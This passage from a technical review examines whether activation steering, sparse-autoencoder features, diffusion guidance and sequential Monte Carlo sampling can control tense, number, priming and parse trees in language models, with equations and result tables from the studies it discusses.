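$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a.$$

This edit moves the activation along $a$ by exactly the amount the other sentence requires, whereas a fixed steering vector always adds the same amount. The edit leaves everything orthogonal to $a$ unchanged.

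The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. The effect is the logarithm of the factor by which the edit shifts the odds between the two next words. It is averaged over layers, using the best position in each layer. In the control task, the two correct answers were the arbitrary words "dog" and "give".

| How the direction is found | Effect | Effect beyond the control task |
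|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Distributed alignment search trains the direction on the model's output, so that the edit makes the other sentence's next word as likely as possible. Its large lead disappears after the correction, because it can also force answers unrelated to grammar. The difference in means still performs well, and an effect of 2.91 means the odds changed by a factor of about 18. The probe's direction did slightly better than the difference in means here, whereas Sadeghi and Becker found the opposite for truthfulness and sentiment. The results may differ because of the property or the edit, since Sadeghi and Becker did not copy values between paired sentences.

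The right word to edit also changes from layer to layer, as information moves through the sentence. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the word "No" allows the sentence to continue with "any". Arora and colleagues could change this continuation in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model by editing the representation of "that" in early layers, "has" in middle layers and "landed" in later ones.

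Agreement and "any" depend on a feature of one earlier word. Filler-gap dependencies are closer to what people usually mean by sentence structure. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" (the filler) is the object of "liked", so the place after the verb stays empty (the gap) and the sentence can end there. "I know that the man liked" is incomplete without an object such as "him". English has the same pattern in relative clauses, clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked", and other constructions.

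In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) used the same edit to test whether Pythia treats filler-gap constructions alike. They learned directions from six constructions and tried them on a seventh left out of training. The edits transferred significantly better to the seventh than to two control tasks, one of which had the same next words but no filler. Pythia therefore seems to use part of the same mechanism for sentences that look quite different.

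The transfer was only partial. It was stronger when both fillers were people or both were things, although the grammatical rule is the same for "who" and "what". Directions learned from single clauses also transferred poorly to sentences with the filler and gap in different clauses. In these sentences, the effect dropped at the first verb and recovered towards the second, where the gap could be. As in *CausalGym*, Boguraev and colleagues measured only the next token, such as a full stop instead of "him".

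### Structural priming

People tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just heard, which psychologists call structural priming. For example, English speakers can say "The chef gives a hat to the swimmer" or "The chef gives the swimmer a hat". After hearing an example of the first structure (the prime), they are more likely to use that structure themselves, even with different words.

The same test works on language models, and it covers a whole sentence instead of one word. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, compute the probability of the "to" version as a share of both versions:

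$$P_N(T_{\text{to}} \mid \text{prime}) = \frac{P(T_{\text{to}} \mid \text{prime})}{P(T_{\text{to}} \mid \text{prime}) + P(T_{\text{double}} \mid \text{prime})}.$$

Here $T_{\text{to}}$ and $T_{\text{double}}$ are the two versions of the target sentence. Priming occurs if this share is higher after a prime with "to" than after one without. Arnett and colleagues trained small models on English and one other language. When the second half of training mixed both languages, Dutch, Spanish, Polish and Greek primes all made English sentences with the matching construction more likely. Repeated words can hardly explain this, so the models must represent these constructions in a partly abstract form. Priming from English to the other languages was less reliable. Priming also appears in text that models write themselves. In *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026), models completing sentences produced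 more sentences of the gift type after a matching prime than without any context.

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, produced the priming effect with a steering vector instead of a prime in the prompt. They gave Llama 2 13B several sentences with the same verb and the same construction, recorded the activation at the verb of the last sentence, and averaged this over ten runs. They then added this average to the activation at the verb of another sentence, which had no prime. From layer 15 of 40 onwards, vectors from "to" sentences raised the relative probability of the "to" version, and vectors from the other construction lowered it, for all 22 verbs tested. At layer 10, both kinds of vector often shifted the probability in the same direction.

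Verbs differ in how strongly they favour one construction over another, and Zhou and colleagues found this preference along a single direction in the steering vectors. When they reversed it for each verb, the relation between a verb's preference and the strength of priming also reversed.

Of the edits so far, this is the closest to steering a structure. It shifted the probabilities of whole sentences, although Zhou and colleagues supplied both versions instead of having the model write its own. The case is also unusually easy because the two versions diverge right after the verb, and once a model has written "gives a hat", "to the swimmer" follows from ordinary grammar. A single edit at the right word can settle such a choice, but a whole syntax tree involves many choices.

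### Relations instead of whole trees

The directions above all came from examples that researchers had labelled or paired, but a sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. This small network learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of features, usually a few dozen from a dictionary of hundreds of thousands or more, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026). That study traces features for singular and plural from the prompt to the next word. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports grammatical features that several languages share, and *SLAM* (2026) builds steering directions for syntactic phenomena from public autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2.

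Such features stand for individual grammatical properties. A model could not have a separate feature for every tree, because 20 words can be grouped into nested pairs in about 1.8 billion ways, even before the groups are labeled. The polar probe can represent trees in 128 dimensions because it builds them all from the same few dozen types of relation.

Attention connects tokens with one another, and some attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) specialise in attending from a verb to its subject. When *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) disrupted these heads, the effect on the model's predictions exceeded that of disrupting random heads on only one of two measures, so the information evidently also travels by other routes. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) switched off components one at a time while models transformed sentences,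 and attributes 65% of the total effect to feed-forward blocks and 35% to attention.

Most of the causal evidence comes from small, older models. A newer example uses OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) edited the model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". They moved only "clever", from the role of describing the subject to the role of describing the object, and the model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

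If structure consists of relations between tokens, the usual form of steering has a basic problem. Both probes read the tree from differences between activations, and adding the same vector $v$ to every token leaves these differences as they were:

$$(h_i + v) - (h_j + v) = h_i - h_j.$$

Adding a constant vector therefore cannot change the tree that the probes find at the layer of the edit, however large the steering strength, though later layers may still respond to it in complicated ways. To turn a subject into an object, an edit has to treat the two nouns differently. While a model is still writing the sentence, some of the words in the tree do not exist yet, so the edit has to act through the model's predictions of what comes next.

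## Can activation steering change tense and other grammatical features?

Tense is a good first test because an English sentence usually marks it on a single verb, and ordinary grammar determines the rest. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tried to control the tense of whole sentences generated by the model, rather than only changing the probability of the next word.

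They also tried to set aspect, which describes how an event unfolds in time. English has four aspects: simple ("drives"), progressive ("is driving"), perfect ("has driven") and perfect progressive ("has been driving"). Each combines with past, present and future tense to give twelve forms.

### Directions for tense and aspect

Klerings and colleagues took 692 sentences with a single verb from PropBank, a collection of text with hand-labelled verbs, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write more examples of the rarer forms. This gave them 1,543 labelled sentences. They ran these through the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and combined the activations of each sentence's tokens into one vector per layer. For each class $w$, such as "past", they then computed a direction with a variant of linear discriminant analysis:

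$$\tilde h_w = \frac{\text{Cov}(h_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}(h_w)}{\lVert \text{Cov}(h_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}(h_w)\rVert}.$$

$\mathbb{E}(h_w)$ is the average vector of the class. The pseudo-inverse of the class's covariance matrix, $\text{Cov}(h_w)^{\dagger}$, discounts noisy coordinates, as the best probe does in the toy example. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that this correction may make a direction worse for steering, at least for truthfulness and sentiment. The tense study used corrected directions for all its edits, so it is unclear how well a plain difference in means would have worked.

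Probes detected tense and aspect easily. On 281 separate test sentences, the best probes had F1 scores of 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect. F1 penalises both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1. Probes using only the input embeddings scored above 0.9, which is unsurprising because words like "will" and "had" reveal much about tense and aspect.

The directions for tense and aspect were also nearly at right angles. Klerings and colleagues compared "future minus past" with "progressive minus perfect" and found a cosine of 0.02, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. At the layers where steering worked best, the average cosine over all such pairs was 0.045 in Llama and 0.118 in Qwen. Klerings and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models encode tense and aspect independently. It is weak evidence of any special organisation, though, because two random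 directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016.

### Three edits and three tasks

The simplest edit adds the target direction $\ell_T$ to the activation $h$ at one layer. The second also subtracts the direction $\ell_S$ of the current form with the same strength. The third removes only as much of $\ell_S$ as the activation contains:

$$h + \alpha \ell_T, \qquad h + \alpha \ell_T - \alpha \ell_S, \qquad h + \alpha \ell_T - (h \cdot \ell_S)\,\ell_S.$$

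Suppose the first coordinate stands for past and the second for future, and a past-tense sentence has the activation $(3, 1)$. Steering it towards the future with $\alpha = 5$ gives $(3, 6)$ with the first edit, $(-2, 6)$ with the second and $(0, 6)$ with the third. The second edit overshoots, making the past coordinate negative.

The model wrote text under three conditions:

- In the open-ended task, 83 prompts asked for a sentence on any subject.
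- In the repetition task, the prompt showed two sentences, each followed by a copy of itself, and then a third for the model to copy.
- In the "temporal translation" task, the examples changed the tense or aspect instead, say from "has been visiting" to "has visited", and the model had to change a new sentence in the same way.

In the last two tasks, the prompt called for a different form than the steering did. For example, if the model was copying "I jumped into the lake" while being steered toward the future tense, it had to break the pattern to produce that tense.

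To score an output, Klerings and colleagues fed it back into the same model without steering and applied their probes. Efficacy is the share of all test cases in which the probe detected the target form and the text was not degenerate (it had a verb and was not too repetitive). Selectivity is the share in which the other property also stayed the same. Turning "He has earned a six figure salary" into "He is earning a six figure salary" counts towards both, because the aspect changes and the tense does not.

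### How often steering worked

In open-ended sentences, steering set the tense in 94% of cases in Llama and 96% in Qwen, and the aspect in 66% and 51%. When the prompt called for another form, the success rate fell to between 18% (aspect in both models) and 73% (tense in Qwen).

These results are best cases, because Klerings and colleagues searched all layers and a range of strengths for every task and method and reported the most effective setting. In Raj's experiments with other behaviours, chosen settings often worked less well than expected on new prompts. The open-ended task is also easier, since an unsteered model will sometimes write in the target tense. The test set for the other two tasks excluded sentences that already had the target form, so their lower figures are a better measure of what steering can do.

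The probes used as judges read the finished text rather than the edited activations, which makes the evaluation less circular. But they were trained on sentences with one verb each, and steered outputs often have several. In "I am a student who has been a vegetarian for years", it is unclear which verb's aspect the probe should report. A grammatical parser or human readers would have provided an independent check.

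Subtracting the current form in full usually made steering worse, lowering both selectivity and efficacy, the latter by an average of 4% in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen. Removing only the part that was present mostly avoided this, but simple addition worked about as well as either method.

Selectivity was below 50% on average, which seems odd if the two directions are nearly orthogonal. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the edits were too large and changed more than intended. Later layers may also mix the two properties even if their directions are orthogonal at one layer. But selectivity is low partly because it counts only successful cases, so it can never exceed efficacy. Where steering sets the aspect 18% of the time, selectivity is at most 18% even if the tense never changes.

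### Strength, layer and side effects

The best strength was 5 to 25 in Llama and 100 to 250 in Qwen. The directions all have length 1, so these numbers are the lengths of the added vectors. Qwen's activations are much longer to begin with. A vector of length 10 added at right angles turns an activation of length 10 by 45 degrees, but turns one of length 200 by less than 3 degrees. Activations also get longer from layer to layer, and the best strength tended to grow with them.

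In Llama, steering worked best at layers 11 to 13 for tense and layers 14 to 19 for aspect. The best layers in Qwen were 20 to 24.

Even successful steering often changed what the sentence was about. When the prompt asked for any sentence, Llama's unsteered output described a sunset over the ocean. Steering towards the present produced a self-introduction by a 25-year-old vegetarian, and steering towards the future produced an announcement of a new policy for schools. The vectors apparently also encode some of the topics that tend to occur with a tense. BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, averaged 0.56 between steered and unsteered open-ended sentences, compared with 0.69 for repetition and 0.77 for temporal translation, where the prompt restricts the content.

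Efficacy doesn't measure this kind of damage. In one repetition example, the model should have copied "He has thought about this." Steering towards the past produced "He had not thought about anything else", which has the right tense but roughly the opposite meaning.

### Why the position matters

To find out where the edit should go, Klerings and colleagues varied its position in a handful of examples. In one of them, Llama had to repeat "It is snowing" while they steered it towards the past:

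| Position of the edit | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Final token of the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Generated "It", just before the verb | It was snowing. |
| Generated "is" | It is snowing. |
| All generated verb tokens | It is snowing. |
| Last token at every step of generation | It was a day… |

The model chooses the verb from its activation at "It", so an edit there turns "is" into "was". An edit at "is" comes too late, because the word is already on the page. If the steering continues after it has done its job, it interferes with the next choice as well, and the model writes "a day" where "snowing" should be. (By the study's definitions this would probably still count as a success, as the sentence has a verb in the past tense and no repetition.)

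Editing the prompt worked only if the edit covered every token of the verb, presumably because the model could otherwise still copy "is" from the unedited tokens. In the temporal translation task, no edit to the prompt worked. Klerings and colleagues attribute this to the more complex reasoning the task requires. However, in the example they show, the prompt sentence "It was snowing" is already in the target tense, the past, so steering its verb towards the past would change little.

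The case study covers only two tenses and three sentences per task, but it suggests that bad timing may explain some of the failures in the large experiments. Those experiments steered at every step, the same schedule that produced "It was a day". Steering only just before the verb is a simple kind of conditional steering, and it would need a way to detect when a verb is due.

### The same feature in several languages

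Brinkmann, who also worked on the tense study, had earlier steered grammar in translations with Wendler and colleagues. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), they trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Llama 3 8B and of Aya 23 8B, a model built for 23 languages. They looked for features that represent the same grammatical property in many languages. One feature, for example, was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

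The team then had the models translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set one such feature to a chosen value. If $f_k(x)$ is the feature's current value in the activation $x$, $v_k$ its direction and $c$ the chosen value, the edit amounts to

$$x' = x + \big(c - f_k(x)\big)\,v_k.$$

They applied this edit only at the last token of each generation step and tried to change tense, number and gender (except in Turkish, which has no grammatical gender), with 64 examples per setting. Editing a single feature was often enough to change the translation, for example from present to past tense, again according to probes on the same model, but for some properties it often wasn't.

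Brinkmann and colleagues report that steering rarely changed other properties, but their selectivity scores can't be compared with the much lower ones in the later tense study. They define selectivity as the share of all translations in which the other properties stayed the same, whether or not the steering worked. An edit that does nothing would therefore score 100% on their measure and zero on the one in the tense study.

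The values that worked were usually far above those in normal text, differed by language and property, and sometimes produced nonsense, such as one token repeated over and over. Some features that strongly affected the probes had little effect on the translations.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) provides further evidence that grammatical directions carry over between languages. For subject-verb agreement and filler-gap sentences, edits learned in one language had more effect on the same phenomenon in another language than on a different grammatical phenomenon.

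### Singular as the absence of plural

Number shows that a grammatical contrast need not be symmetrical. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) compared pairs of prompts such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". They copied the value of one feature of the noun's input embedding from one prompt to the other, and measured how far the model's preference for singular over plural verbs moved. A value of 1 means that it moved all the way to the preference in the other prompt. These are the results for the strongest feature in each model:

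| Model | Plural changed to singular | Singular changed to plural |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Nearly all the features found in the embeddings were high for plural nouns and low for singular ones. The models seem to mark the plural and represent the singular as its absence, so removing "plural" makes a noun singular. Removing it was easier than adding it in Pythia and Gemma, but harder in Llama. Pythia spreads the plural over several features, one of which responds mainly to people ("women", "children") and another to objects ("lamps", "trucks"). The larger models each had one dominant feature, which should make them easier to steer.

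Solinsky and Pakhomov also found a feature in Pythia that looked like part of the agreement mechanism, and raising its activation reliably produced plural verbs. But in ordinary sentences like "The man that the dogs see", the feature followed the number of "dogs", although the next verb has to agree with "man". So steering a feature can control a grammatical property even if the model doesn't use that feature to get the property right.

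### Voice, word order and clause type

There is little evidence on other kinds of grammar. In the widest catalogue, *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked for autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B for 145 linguistic properties of English and Chinese, including the passive voice, relative clauses, cleft sentences and questions. They tested steering on only six of these properties. The two grammatical ones with published results are the past tense and linking verbs such as "is" and "seems".

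Jing and colleagues found that raising a past-tense feature made the past tense more prominent in 12% of outputs, compared with 4% for random features. For linking verbs, the figures were 52% and 24%. They used GPT-4o as the judge because human readers could hardly see the effect of a single feature in one layer. Klerings and colleagues reached 94% in a version of the same model, though the tasks and measures differ. Directions computed from labelled sentences, with a layer and strength chosen for the purpose, seem to control tense far better than a single autoencoder feature.

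The closest test of word order uses pairs like "men and women", where both orders are grammatical but one is more common. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, collected 75 such pairs in eight languages and trained a probe on Qwen3 4B to predict how strongly each language prefers one order. Steering along the probe's direction weakened the model's preferences. "Men and women" became less likely in English and more likely in Turkish, where the model prefers the reverse order. In Japanese and Chinese, the preference was so strong that little changed.

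Steering may still be able to impose an order, because the experiment did not really test this. The probe was trained to predict how far the probability of one order was from 50%. That distance is the same whichever order is ahead, so the probe's direction need not contain information about which word comes first. The preference for "men and women" also weakened when Yang and colleagues subtracted the vector, while over all pairs the weakening was clearest when they added it, so some of the effect may be general disturbance. As in the priming experiments, they scored two given versions instead of letting the model write.

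There is evidence that steering can control tense, aspect, number and gender in text that a model writes freely, with tense the most reliable. There seem to be no published tests of whether steering can turn active sentences into passive ones, statements into questions, or simple sentences into complex ones, although *SLAM* builds steering directions for some syntactic phenomena.

Some of these might work much like tense. After "The cat", the choice between "chased" and "was chased" also comes at one position, and a model that has written "was chased" can continue from there. A question in English often differs from a statement at the first word. Keeping the meaning is harder, since the passive of "The dog chased the cat" has to start with "the cat". McCoy and colleagues did move a word from one role to another, but with an edit computed for the specific word and roles. Sentence complexity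 isn't decided at one position. A model can add a clause after almost any noun or verb, and whether it should depends on how many it has already written.

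## Can a model be made to produce a given parse tree?

A sentence's tense mostly depends on one verb, whereas a parse tree constrains every word. Researchers have made models follow given trees in two ways. Some edit the vectors from which an unusual kind of language model produces a whole sentence at once. Others have an ordinary model write several candidate sentences in parallel and drop those that deviate from the tree, without editing any vectors.

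### The size of the task

Consider first only how the words group, ignoring what kind of phrase each group is. If every group has two parts, a sentence of $n$ words divides into a left and a right part at one of $n-1$ points, and each part divides again in the same way. The number of possible groupings is therefore

$$B(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} B(k)\,B(n-k), \qquad B(1) = 1.$$

A parse tree can group three words in 2 ways, four words in 5, and ten words in 4,862. It also labels each group. With five possible labels for each of its nine groups, a ten-word sentence would have about 9.5 billion labelled trees, although English uses only a small fraction of them.

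The words then have to fit the tree. Xefteri and colleagues give this five-word template as an example:

```
S
├── NP: ? (the "there" of "there is")
└── VP
    ├── ? (verb)
    ├── ADVP: ? (adverb)
    └── NP: ? ? (determiner, noun)
```

"There is always a chance" fits. GPT-4 filled the template with "There is clearly a big problem", which has an adjective too many.

The usual measure of success is bracketing F1, which compares the phrases of the target tree with those of the output. A phrase counts as correct if its label, first word and last word all match. The template has five phrases, which cover words 1–5, 1, 2–5, 3 and 4–5. In GPT-4's sentence, they cover words 1–6, 1, 2–6, 3 and 4–6. Two of the five match, so the F1 is 40%, even though a reader would call the sentence nearly right. Conversely, a set of sentences can have a high average F1 even when many of them contain an error.

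### Following a gradient through a diffusion model

A model that writes from left to right fixes each word before it produces the rest of the sentence. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Thickstun and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with a small language model that works on all positions at once. In training, the model learned to recover the word vectors of real sentences after random noise had been added to them. To write new text, Diffusion-LM starts with a vector of pure noise at each position and removes the noise in many small steps.

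To impose a tree, Li and colleagues trained a second network, a parser that estimates from the noisy vectors how probable the target tree is. Generation then goes as follows:

1. Draw a random vector for every position.
2. Let the diffusion model compute a slightly less noisy version of all the vectors.
3. Change these vectors in the direction that makes the target tree more probable according to the parser, without making them too improbable according to the diffusion model. Do this three times.
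4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until 200 steps are complete, then replace each vector with the most probable word.

If $x_t$ stands for all the vectors at step $t$ (the steps count down to 0) and $c$ for the target tree, the third step follows the gradient of

$$\lambda \log p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) + \log p(c \mid x_{t-1}).$$

The first term keeps the text fluent, and the number $\lambda$ sets how much fluency counts relative to the tree.

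This is a form of steering, but it differs greatly from adding a steering vector. The method computes a new edit at every step, and the edit varies by position and depends on the current state of the rest of the sentence.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 200 trees from restaurant reviews, with 50 sentences per tree. In a second task, the target was a single phrase at a given place, such as a verb phrase spanning the seventh to tenth words. FUDGE, one of the comparison methods, leaves a left-to-right model unchanged and reweights the candidates for each next word using a classifier's prediction of whether the finished sentence will meet the target. The fine-tuned models learned from pairs of targets and matching sentences.

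| Method | Whole tree (F1) | Single phrase (exact match) |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 17.9 | 54.2 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, sampling | 64.8 | 26.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, beam search | 76.4 | 54.4 |
| Diffusion-LM | 86.0 | 93.8 |

The lead over fine-tuning is surprising, because fine-tuning changes the whole model for this one purpose. Li and colleagues attribute it to the order in which the models write. In one of their examples, Diffusion-LM wrote "family friendly Indian food", four words where the tree had room for three, but it also left out a conjunction, so the rest of the sentence lined up with the tree again. In another example, fine-tuned GPT-2 wrote a restaurant name one word too short, and most of what followed was out of place.

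The test was narrow, though. Diffusion-LM had 80 million parameters and was trained for this task only on restaurant reviews, and the target trees came from similar reviews. It is unclear how well it would handle trees that are rare in such text. When the sentence also had to mention a particular fact, such as the type of food, the F1 for the tree fell to 74.8 and the text became less fluent. Generation took seven times as long as with an ordinary model.

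### What later diffusion models have added

On the same restaurant data, *A Cheaper and Better Diffusion Language Model with Soft-Masked Noise* (2023) raised the F1 for trees to 86.6, and to 89.7 with BERT. The method obscures the most informative words first during training, so the model fills in easy words like "is" and "an" before the rest during generation. Generating 50 sentences took 68 seconds, compared with 80 for Diffusion-LM, but took 700 with BERT.

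Later work has mostly turned to other kinds of structure. *Syntax-Guided Diffusion Language Models with User-Integrated Personalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that generates a sequence of parts of speech, then words to match. The model generates this sequence itself, so the user does not specify a tree. *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling* (Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model to produce a vector that steers an ordinary left-to-right model. This might combine the strengths of both kinds of model, but the paper targeted attributes like sentiment and toxicity.

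A more relevant result is about the classifier. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*, steered a diffusion model called PLAID towards patterns such as "the second word is *cat*". For patterns of this type, no trained classifier is necessary, because the probability of a match follows from the model's current word probabilities. Suppose the pattern allows only "cat" and "cut", and the model currently gives "c" a probability of 0.7 in the first place, "a" 0.3 and "u" 0.5 in the second, and "t" 0.5 in the third. The probability of a match is then

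$$0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.28,$$

and the gradient of its logarithm shows how to change the vectors.

With this exact gradient, 92.9% of the outputs matched their pattern, compared with at most 2.3% when the gradient came from a trained classifier, as in Diffusion-LM. The classifiers worked reasonably well, and steering with the best one raised its average score from 0.4 to 0.6, but the text still rarely matched. This is another case in which detecting a property was not enough to control it. Diffusion-LM may have avoided this problem because its F1 metric gives partial credit, while this test required a full match, or because restaurant reviews vary so little.

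Kim and colleagues note that their method could in theory extend to nested structures of limited length, and *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) already makes diffusion models follow the grammars of programming languages. Those grammars define exactly which programs are well formed. But a method for English still has to rely on a trained parser, because English has no complete set of such rules and a sentence can have several possible trees.

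### Sampling sentences and checking them against the tree

Xefteri and colleagues use a trained parser too, but only to choose between candidate texts. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the language model writes sentence $y$, and $\varphi(t \mid y)$ the probability that the parser assigns to the target tree $t$ when it reads $y$. By Bayes' rule, the sentences to aim for have the distribution

$$P(y \mid t) = \frac{p(y)\,\varphi(t \mid y)}{Z(t)}, \qquad Z(t) = \sum_{y} p(y)\,\varphi(t \mid y).$$

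For the template above, the parser gives a probability of 0.99 to the right tree for both "There is always a chance" and "There is never a reason". The language model gives the first sentence a probability of $2.95 \times 10^{-13}$ and the second $0.87 \times 10^{-13}$, so the first should appear 3.4 times as often. "There is clearly a big problem" has the wrong tree and should never appear.

$Z(t)$ is the probability that a sentence the model writes without guidance has the tree $t$. Nobody can compute it exactly, because it is a sum over all possible sentences. It is also tiny for most trees, so writing unguided sentences until one fits would take far too long. The method therefore has to check sentences while they are still incomplete.

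This requires a parser that works word by word. Tetratagging, which Kitaev and Klein introduced in 2020, turns a tree into two tags per word. It first splits every group with more than two parts into pairs. In the example, the verb phrase has three parts, so "always" and "a chance" form an additional group without a label. The tags are then:

| Word | Tag for the word | Tag for the smallest group that joins it to the next word |
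|---|---|---|
| There | left, NP | left, S |
| is | left | right, VP |
| always | left, ADVP | right |
| a | left | right, NP |
| chance | right | none |

"Left" and "right" show whether the word or group is the left or right half of the next larger group. The whole sentence counts as a left half by convention. Together, the nine tags determine the tree.

The tagger is a copy of the language model with a small added layer that predicts the tags from the last-layer activations, much as a probe would. Xefteri and colleagues trained it on the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences parsed by hand. It receives only the words so far, so its tags are often guesses. On ordinary sentences, the GPT-2 version reaches a parsing F1 of 69 and the Llama version 72. A second tagger, based on BERT, processes the finished sentence and reaches 95.

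The sampling method, called sequential Monte Carlo, extends several candidate sentences together. Each candidate has a weight. After every new word $y_n$, the method multiplies the weight by

$$\frac{p(y_n \mid y_{<n})}{Q(y_n \mid y_{<n})} \times \psi_n.$$

$y_{<n}$ stands for the words before $y_n$, and $\psi_n$ is the probability that the tagger gives to the target's two tags at this word. $Q$ is the distribution the method draws words from. If $Q$ is the language model itself, the fraction is 1.

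Suppose there are six candidates with equal weights, and all begin with "There is". One continues with "always" and the others with "a", "no", "one", "some" and "nothing". The target requires an adverb here, so the tagger might give its tags a probability of 0.9 after "always" and 0.02 after each of the others. The method now checks how evenly the weight is spread, using

$$\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1}{0.81 + 5 \times 0.0004} \approx 1.2.$$

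So the effective sample size is only slightly more than one. Since this is less than a quarter of six, the method draws six new candidates from the old ones in proportion to their weights. On average, 5.4 of them will be copies of "There is always", which can then continue in different ways. When all candidates have the required number of words, the BERT tagger's scores replace the provisional ones, and the method draws a sentence according to the final weights.

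### Where the improvement comes from

The headline result is that bracketing F1 rose from 12.3 to 93.7 for GPT-2 Large, and from 35.3 to 93.1 for Llama 3 8B with five examples in the prompt. (GPT-2 got no prompt, so its 12.3 is the score of sentences that have the right length but were written without any knowledge of the tree.) The full results show which part of the method matters most:

| Model | Words drawn from | One sentence | Choice among finished sentences | Sequential Monte Carlo |
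|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | the model | 12.3 | 21.2 | 28.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | the model and parts of speech | 82.9 | 91.2 | 93.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | the model | 35.3 | 64.4 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | the model and parts of speech | 86.8 | 92.2 | 93.1 |

In the second and fourth rows, $Q$ combines the language model's probabilities with those of a simple model that estimates how likely each word is given its part of speech and that of the next word, both taken from the target tree. This alone raises GPT-2 from 12.3 to 82.9, before a tagger scores anything. Weighing finished sentences adds 8 points, and replacing weak candidates during generation adds 2 or 3 more.

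So most of the improvement comes from telling the model which part of speech to write next. That is a legitimate use of the target, but it makes the result weaker evidence of control over nested structure. The test sentences were short, with 8.5 words on average and 20 at most, and in short sentences the parts of speech usually determine the tree. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) gives two sentences that have the same parts of speech but different trees. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", "with a spoon" modifies the verb, while in "I liked the twist in the plot", "in the plot" modifies "the twist". A test with pairs like this would better show how much the tagger contributes.

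The 301 target trees come from a dataset that Chen and colleagues built in 2019 for syntactically controlled paraphrase, a task in which a system must express the meaning of one sentence using the structure of another. Xefteri and colleagues dropped the requirement to preserve meaning, which makes the task much easier. They scored the results with a separate parser that had also produced the target trees, so the scores would not reveal mistakes that the parser makes consistently.

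### Cost and fluency

With parts of speech, the method needed six candidates, and using more helped little. Without them, it used 20. Each candidate takes about as much computation as generating a sentence normally, plus the computation for running the taggers.

*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Hoover Vigly and colleagues, 2026) uses such sampling to make small models include a particular construction, such as "enjoy" followed by an "-ing" form, in conversations with people learning English. Short programs replaced the tagger. Using eight candidates raised a half-billion-parameter model's success rate from 58% to 98%. Llama 3.1 8B with 32 candidates wrote 60 words per minute, which is slower than learners read.

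Xefteri and colleagues conclude that their method does not compromise fluency, which holds for GPT-2 but less so for Llama. Steering raised the average log-probability of GPT-2's sentences from −52.6 to −48.0 but lowered that of Llama's from −23.1 to −30.0. Spread over 8.5 words, Llama's drop makes each word a little less than half as probable. Some loss is unavoidable, since the unsteered model was free to choose easier sentences. Steering also made GPT-2's output repetitive. The share of different words in the text it wrote for a given tree fell from 90% to 56%, whereas Llama's stayed at 88%.

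A related weakness is that the tagger evaluates only the words so far. The method fixes the number of words in advance, and a sentence may reach that number before it is complete. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) solves this for simpler constraints. Its method trains a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model, and uses it to calculate how likely each possible next word is to lead to a text that meets the constraint. If the text has to end with "in the park", a method that only rules out impossible words may write something unrelated and then attach the phrase. The paper's method wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park". It also guarantees that the text meets the constraint, but only if a simple automaton can check the constraint word by word, as it can for a keyword or a length. It is harder to check whether an English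 sentence has a given tree.

### Asking for the tree in the prompt

The simplest method is to put the tree in the prompt. Xefteri and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, which reached an F1 of 47.2 without examples and 53.3 with five. With examples, only 19.5% of its sentences had exactly the right tree, and 43.4% had the right number of words. It tended to add adjectives, adverbs and commas.

They also put a sentence with exactly the target tree in the prompt, and GPT-4 still scored only 70.2. They describe this as a failure to copy, but the prompt presented the sentence as an example and then asked for a sentence, so GPT-4 may have tried to write a different one.

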